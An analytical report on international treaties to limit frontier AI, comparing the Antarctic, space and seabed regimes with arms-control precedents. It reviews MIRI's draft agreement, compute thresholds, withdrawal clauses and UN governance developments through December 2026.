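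Mathlouthi leaves ownership aside and argues that customary law requires the United States, even though it is not a party to UNCLOS, to prevent harm from pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects in advance. Article 209(2) of UNCLOS, which says that national rules for seabed mining must be at least as effective as the international ones, does not bind a non-party, but it is still evidence of what due diligence requires. Sediment from a mine can drift out of the licensed area into someone else's, and the licensing state would have no international regulator with which to share the responsibility. This is the most persuasive of the arguments against the American position, partly because it is more limited and would not stop a mine that was run carefully.

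Members of the ISA have firmer duties. Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights in minerals that a company has taken outside the treaty. A legal opinion for Greenpeace (2026) concludes that the Netherlands must also take reasonable measures to keep its nationals and the companies it controls from mining the Area that way. The opinion discusses Allseas, an offshore contractor that works with The Metals Company. *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, reads Article 137(3) more narrowly, as covering only rights in the minerals and not every related business. On that reading, the article would stop a refinery in Japan from buying the nodules but might not stop a Dutch firm from operating the ship. The Metals Company has secured a site for a possible refinery in Texas, where Article 137 would not apply.

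In July Carvalho proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber whether non-appropriation is customary law and what members must refuse to recognise. Antsygina, in *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*, observes that the proposal named no state, although its target was obvious. Russia supported it, and China supported it in principle but suggested different questions. Many others thought the wording was not ready, and Britain asked what needed clarifying. The Assembly can vote when consensus fails, but it postponed the matter to 2027, by which time NOAA may already have made its decision.

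### How a state leaves

| | How a state can leave | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | By written notice, at any time | One year |
| UNCLOS | By written notice, with or without reasons | One year |
| Antarctic Treaty | Only if an amendment adopted by a review conference has not taken effect within two years | Two years |

Any Consultative Party has been able to call a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty since 1991, but none has. No state has left any of the three treaties, though Saudi Arabia has withdrawn from the later Moon Agreement, which has far fewer members.

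Governments have different reasons for joining and staying in each treaty. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits little that they want to do. UNCLOS is a package, so a government that rejected it over the seabed rules would also give up its treaty rights to a 200-mile economic zone and to passage through foreign straits. The United States is unusual in having less to lose by staying out, because it announced in 1983 that it would follow most of the convention's other rules as custom, and its navy can insist on passage without a treaty. In Antarctica, a Consultative Party can block a measure it opposes, whereas if it left, it would still have stations on the continent but no say over the rules.

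This record is therefore weak evidence of whether states would stay in an agreement that required large sacrifices, as an AI treaty with a binding cap would. Giving every member a veto might keep more states in, but any member could then block updates to the cap as technology changes.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks instead at arms control and environmental treaties, where governments did give something up. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognise its departure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end the whole agreement after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. None of the treaties Finke surveys sets conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and the restrictions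 end for everyone.

### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement to cap training compute, with weaker AI powers outside it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

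The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months. If an outsider got enough chips to match the cap and started building, members who gave notice that day would be free of the treaty when the outsider was ready to train. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that an earlier study compared.

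The calculation assumes that members spot the site at once. If they notice it after two months, the outsider finishes it in month four, while members remain under the cap until month six. With the 100,000 chips from the earlier examples, the outsider could complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in those two months. Monitoring chip sales would help more than shortening the notice period, because members could act before construction began.

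Between the two leading members, a notice period has a different effect, because leaving lawfully would bring almost no head start. If the United States gave notice on a Monday, China could give its own on Tuesday and leave one day after the United States did. A government that wanted a head start would have to prepare in secret before giving notice, or break the cap without giving notice.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the naval treaty. That precedent is weak because the naval treaty also allowed withdrawal, and Japan withdrew when it wanted more ships. A state determined to leave will probably do so whatever the treaty says, but a withdrawal clause at least obliges it to warn the others.

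### What an outsider gains

| | Gain from staying outside | What members can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Almost none at present | Transport, ports and scientific cooperation |
| Space | Small, since the treaty forbids little | Launches and cooperation |
| Seabed | An earlier start and no ISA royalty | Legal title to the minerals, and some partners |
| Frontier AI | Customers and a military lead | Chips, cloud services and access to markets |

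More than 130 countries have never joined the Antarctic Treaty and could open a mine in Antarctica without breaking it, but none has tried. Pakistan set up a summer station there in 1991 and joined the treaty only in 2012, and it did other countries no harm in the meantime.

For seabed mining, the royalty rate matters less than when mining can begin. Estimates commissioned by Greenpeace suggest that one of the first three mines would earn about $1.85 billion a year before costs, so a 2 percent royalty would come to $37 million a year. The Metals Company lost about $320 million in 2025 and needs permission to mine far more than it needs a lower royalty. The harm to ISA members is limited. They may lose reserved sites, and mining may damage the ocean floor, but their own contractors can continue as before and mines on land will go on supplying the same metals.

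In AI, a country that stays outside an agreement gains more when others show restraint. Suppose five equally good developers, each in a different country, share a $100 billion market, with $20 billion each. If only one keeps improving its models, it might eventually take most of the market. This example is too simple, because the other four could still sell their existing models and governments might ban the fifth developer's. But it shows why an agreement that nearly everyone obeys may be the most tempting one to avoid. The outsider's army would also benefit, and if one of the outsider's models caused a catastrophe, members would suffer despite their restraint.

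Which countries stay outside therefore matters more than how many do. A country with no chip industry would struggle to develop frontier AI outside the treaty if members refused to sell it chips. This would be a stronger sanction than refusing title to seabed nodules, because it would prevent development, while refusing title only makes the nodules harder to sell. It would not work against the United States, where most of the leading chip designers and AI developers are based, and it would work only partly against China, which makes some of its own chips.

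Members could also adapt Article 137 and bar their residents from buying access to models trained outside the treaty. They could enforce this ban fairly well against banks and hospitals, but much less effectively against people who download a model's weights.

Customary law might also apply to a state that stays outside an AI treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Under Mathlouthi's reasoning about pollution, a treaty's compute cap would not bind the outsider but could be evidence of what reasonable care requires. However, the duty to prevent pollution grew out of decades of disputes about smoke, rivers and the sea. States have no comparable record of treating a risky training run as a wrong to their neighbours, so an outsider could plausibly deny that a similar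 duty exists for AI.

### A club or a universal body

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, with other countries further behind. A treaty between these two governments alone would cover nearly all frontier training, and it would be easier to change because they would not have to persuade a hundred others. Adding capable members can also make a treaty more likely to fail. If a cap fails when any capable member leaves, and each has a 95 percent chance of staying for another year, the chance that two members both stay is 0.95², or about 90 percent. With ten capable members, the chance that all stay is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Members that could not build a frontier model do not affect this calculation.

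Universal membership has drawbacks that are visible at the ISA. Only 85 member states attended its Assembly in July 2026. Its finance committee reported that 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions and six had never paid anything. One vote per state would also give the United States and China only about 1 percent of the votes between them, and neither would accept a cap on those terms.

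But a club of states makes rules for people who have no say in them. A country outside it may see a limit set by the United States and China as a way to protect their lead, and may offer developers a site for a data centre. The two governments would also need cooperation from countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which supply chipmaking equipment, and excluding those countries from the decisions would make that cooperation harder to get.

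The history of the commons treaties mildly favours starting with a small group of states. Twelve states wrote the Antarctic Treaty, which now has 58 parties. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the main terms of the Outer Space Treaty before they opened it to all states. The seabed talks included nearly every country from the start, lasted much longer and failed to bring in the United States. But three cases are little evidence, and the seabed talks were also harder because they dealt with money.

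A treaty open to new members needs a rule for when they gain a vote. The Antarctic test would backfire in AI, because giving votes to states that carry out substantial frontier training would give governments a reason to start the activity that the treaty was meant to restrain. Some countries have built Antarctic stations partly to gain a vote, but an extra station does far less harm than an extra frontier developer. A better test would be whether a state admits inspectors, enforces chip controls or hosts monitored data centres.

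The ISA's system of chambers could give different groups some protection. Suppose that an AI council had separate chambers for frontier developers, chip suppliers and states that mainly use AI. If the developers' chamber contained only the United States and China, it would take both to form a majority, so neither could block a decision alone. Each would almost certainly demand a veto. The council could then raise or lower the cap only when both states agreed, but the other chambers could still reject a bargain that served only those two. The ISA's presumption in favour of applications would be dangerous in such a council, because a divided council could not stop a training run that its experts had wrongly approved.

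Choosing members by existing alliance leaves gaps in an agreement's coverage of the chip supply chain. An agreement between NATO members and China would include the Netherlands but leave out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the home of TSMC. Japan and South Korea could sign, but Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object to any wording that treated it as a state. Taiwan already takes part in the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, of which China is also a member, as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI agreement might admit Taiwan as a "chip-producing entity" in the same way, if China were willing to accept a similar compromise.

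## What drafters of AI treaties have borrowed

People who have drafted or outlined treaties on frontier AI have borrowed mainly from arms control, especially the nuclear agreements, and very little from the regimes for Antarctica, space and the seabed. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. It acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist yet.

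### Two compute thresholds

The MIRI draft limits the total compute of each new training run:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training compute that would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though people could go on using both. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they call their numbers guesses.

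A limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI also wrote a version of the draft for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, argues that the chip limit would make an illegally large training run on unmonitored chips too slow to be feasible. It gives the speed of an H100 as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the training program uses 40 percent of that, 16 chips perform

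16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The argument therefore works for the ban but not for the monitoring rule, because within those 18 days an owner could secretly finish a run that needed approval. Sixty such groups working together over the internet could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, if slow connections did not delay them. The draft would treat the linked groups as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would first have to find them in sixty ordinary buildings.

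### A ban on research

Better training methods would weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after four years what takes 3⁴ × 10²⁴, or about 8 × 10²⁵, at the start. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

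MIRI would therefore restrict research as well. Article VIII of the website version covers research on better methods for making frontier models, training spread over many sites or consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. Slow connections currently make distributed training take much longer, so restricting research on it also protects the chip limit.

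The commons treaties protect scientific research. Article II of the Antarctic Treaty provides for freedom of scientific investigation, and even the Antarctic mining ban exempts science. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict AI research, drawing on the restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

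The restrictions on research would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, without the building and electricity that a training run needs. An American court might also rule that a ban on publishing the algorithm violates free speech. The number of skilled people also matters less as AI models become able to do more of the research.

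### A council of two or fifteen

MIRI's two versions differ on who would be in charge. In the paper, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which can admit other states. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that the agreement would be easy to change. They also give special weight to each government's own monitoring of the other.

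The website version would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each party would have one vote in its conference, and its council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, and no member would have a veto, so eight members could order the inspection of an American data centre over Washington's objection. The two leading states would be more likely to accept the paper's version, but it would give other states little protection against a bargain between them.

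The agency in the MIRI draft takes its structure from the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, but has a weaker voting rule for challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The MIRI draft requires a majority to approve it first, so a divided council would block the inspection. Even under the convention's stronger rule, no government had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

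The agency's director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is one of the few powers in the draft with a close counterpart in a commons regime. The ISA's exploration rules let its secretary-general take temporary measures for up to 90 days to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, until the Council decides what to do. However, stopping a frontier developer would cost far more than stopping an exploration ship.

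### The precedents MIRI names

MIRI adds notes on precedent to the articles of its draft. Those on the preamble, the main ban and the agency name the following:

| Part of the draft | Precedent | What MIRI takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A shared danger, with peaceful benefits for members |
| Article I: no superintelligence | NPT | A short opening commitment |
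| | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | A ban on a new technology |
| Article III: the agency | OPCW | A conference, a council and a secretariat |
| | IAEA | Regional seats and voting rules |
| | INF and START missile treaties | A less centralised alternative |

MIRI used the laser protocol as an example of governments preventing a threat before it existed, but the protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers, not their development, as MIRI acknowledges in the annotations. The Antarctic mining ban would have been a better example because it covers a whole activity that nobody had started. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit would also have worked.

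The IAEA also offers a way to include Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by its principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. This is a closer precedent for an AI treaty than Taiwan's participation in the tuna commission, because it involves inspectors and sensitive technology.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likens the draft to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, one of the drafters added the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The speaker warned against concluding that such a treaty would be normal or easy. Scher and colleagues also caution in writing that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a measure, not that it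 will work for AI.

### Less drastic proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let frontier development continue under supervision. Any developer above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of its models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits. According to the summary *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the treaty would pause AI once the institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable.

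The MIRI draft halts large training runs until governments agree that they can resume, whereas the Conditional Treaty allows them to continue until the institutes object. This makes the Conditional Treaty easier for governments to sign, but it depends on evaluators recognising the danger in time and on governments letting them act.

In a 2025 proposal, Haydn Belfield borrows openly from nuclear governance. An International AI Agency, an "IAEA for AI", would check that each country regulated frontier developers properly. A Secure Chips Agreement, an "NPT for AI", would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Belfield also discusses a partnership among companies, the United States and its allies that would carry out frontier training itself.

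In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Their models were the international civilian bodies for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, which already assess how well governments supervise their industries. Members of the new organisation could refuse to sell chips to an uncertified country or import products made with its AI. Like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the proposal would require governments to supervise their companies, but it adds a penalty for failing to do so that would hurt the country's whole economy.

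Several shorter proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), an essay for TIME, points to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW (AI Red Lines press release). Four days later The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, published principles that cite limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer. The group asks the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards, but states that the goal is not to slow progress. MIRI uses the same precedents to support a halt.

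In the same week, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) responded to warnings from the heads of AI companies by calling for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such limits apply to a process, as bank supervision does, rather than to a place.

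### Seventeen precedents, none from a commons

The table counts the models that each proposal either uses for its main institutions or cites as evidence that governments can act. For the MIRI draft, it covers the preamble, the main ban and the agency.

| Proposal | Nuclear | Chemical | Aviation, shipping and finance | Other | Antarctica, space and seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 4 (NPT, IAEA, INF, START) | 1 (OPCW) | 0 | 1 (blinding lasers) | 0 |
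| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (AI safety institutes) | 0 |
| Belfield | 2 (IAEA, NPT) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trager and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Robinson and Üzümcü | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (infectious diseases) | 0 |
| The Elders | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (ozone) | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **0** |

This is a small selection, and the same treaty can appear more than once. It also leaves out Harding, whose case for the Outer Space Treaty concerned timing and leadership and did not include a draft. Still, researchers show a similar preference. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field, and Wasil and colleagues chose five agreements as case studies, all of which concern weapons or dual-use technology.

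### Why drafters prefer arms control

The main reason is that a data centre, like a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant, stands on a state's territory and often belongs to a company. Drafters who start from arms control can therefore copy rules on what an owner must declare, who may visit and what the owner may hide, without first settling who may own the site.

The rules for civil aviation show that a global system can be built on national sovereignty. Article 1 of the 1944 Chicago Convention recognises each state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, whereas Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out sovereignty over outer space. The aviation regime is also much more detailed than the one for space. Governments agree on common safety standards, an international organisation audits national regulators, and a country can refuse airlines whose home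 regulator is too lax. AI developers look more like airlines than like states exploring the Moon, because they have customers in many countries.

Arms control also offers more experience than the space and seabed mining regimes, which have no comparable record of inspections. The OPCW has 193 member states and a working inspectorate. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

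The inspections that drafters borrow from arms control derive partly from Antarctic inspections. Drafters have good reason to copy the OPCW's later version, because negotiators had already adapted the idea to factories on sovereign soil.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to being a commons agreement, because it protects the ozone layer, which nobody owns. It works by limiting what factories inside each country produce. Three of its rules would be useful for AI. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratifications. They restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer members comply. But unlike chemical companies, which could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up, a developer that gives up frontier training has no equally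 profitable alternative.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and its inspectors weigh what a country holds and compare it with the records. Nobody can weigh a finished computation, and a thief can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. Inspectors can count chips, but chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself.

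Timing is as much a problem in borrowing from nuclear inspections as from Antarctic ones. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a government would need weeks to turn it into a weapon. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a training run at MIRI's upper threshold in seven hours. MIRI would give inspectors continuous access to the chips instead of copying the nuclear timetable.

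The NPT is also unequal. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise never to acquire them, which is one reason India has refused to join. Belfield's partnership could provoke a similar complaint, because frontier training would stay with the United States and its allies. MIRI's draft is fairer in this respect, since its ban covers everyone. But the United States would have to give up its lead in AI, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it has less reason to sign.

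The most serious difficulty is the NPT's record. The treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would otherwise have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. This is a considerable success by ordinary standards. However, MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and by that standard an AI treaty could not allow four such failures.

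MIRI proposes stronger enforcement. Parties would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement and could impose sanctions. If that failed, they could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project. History gives only limited support for this. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq continued its weapons programme in secret. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be credible mainly against weaker countries, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

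Chesterman's point about the power of private companies also applies to the nuclear model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that frontier developers can change global security faster than states can design rules. Tech Policy Press compares some of the developers' safety staff to arms control inspectors, except that they answer to a chief executive and a board. The aviation and finance models meet this objection best because they work through national supervision of companies.

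Governments created the nuclear regime after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis. The treaties on Antarctica and space are partial counterexamples, since governments agreed to them before any disaster there. But those governments gave up much less than governments would give up by limiting frontier AI.

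### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments have agreed on far less than any of these drafts would require. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both exclude military AI, although military use is the subject that the Antarctic and space treaties address most fully. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can set a compute limit or inspect a data centre. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

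The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups had two days to discuss how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, later argued that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed (Finlay 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

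The tone became more urgent in September, when Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by frontier developers was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk*, 2026). At the General Assembly later that month, world leaders called for pacing, coordination and help for countries that lack AI expertise. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, Aguirre (*Statement*, 2026) welcomed these calls but wanted practical solutions. A year earlier, the AI Red Lines campaign had asked governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

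The UN will also have a new Secretary-General in January 2027, when António Guterres steps down after ten years. Guterres has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. A Secretary-General can convene talks and press governments to attend, but cannot make the United States or China accept limits on AI.

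Weak UN texts have led to treaties before. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, more than three years before the Outer Space Treaty made this binding. Its 1970 declaration on the seabed preceded UNCLOS by twelve years. But in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had already told each other they did not intend to put such weapons in orbit, and the resolution recorded a restraint both wanted. The United States and China have announced no comparable understanding on training frontier AI models.
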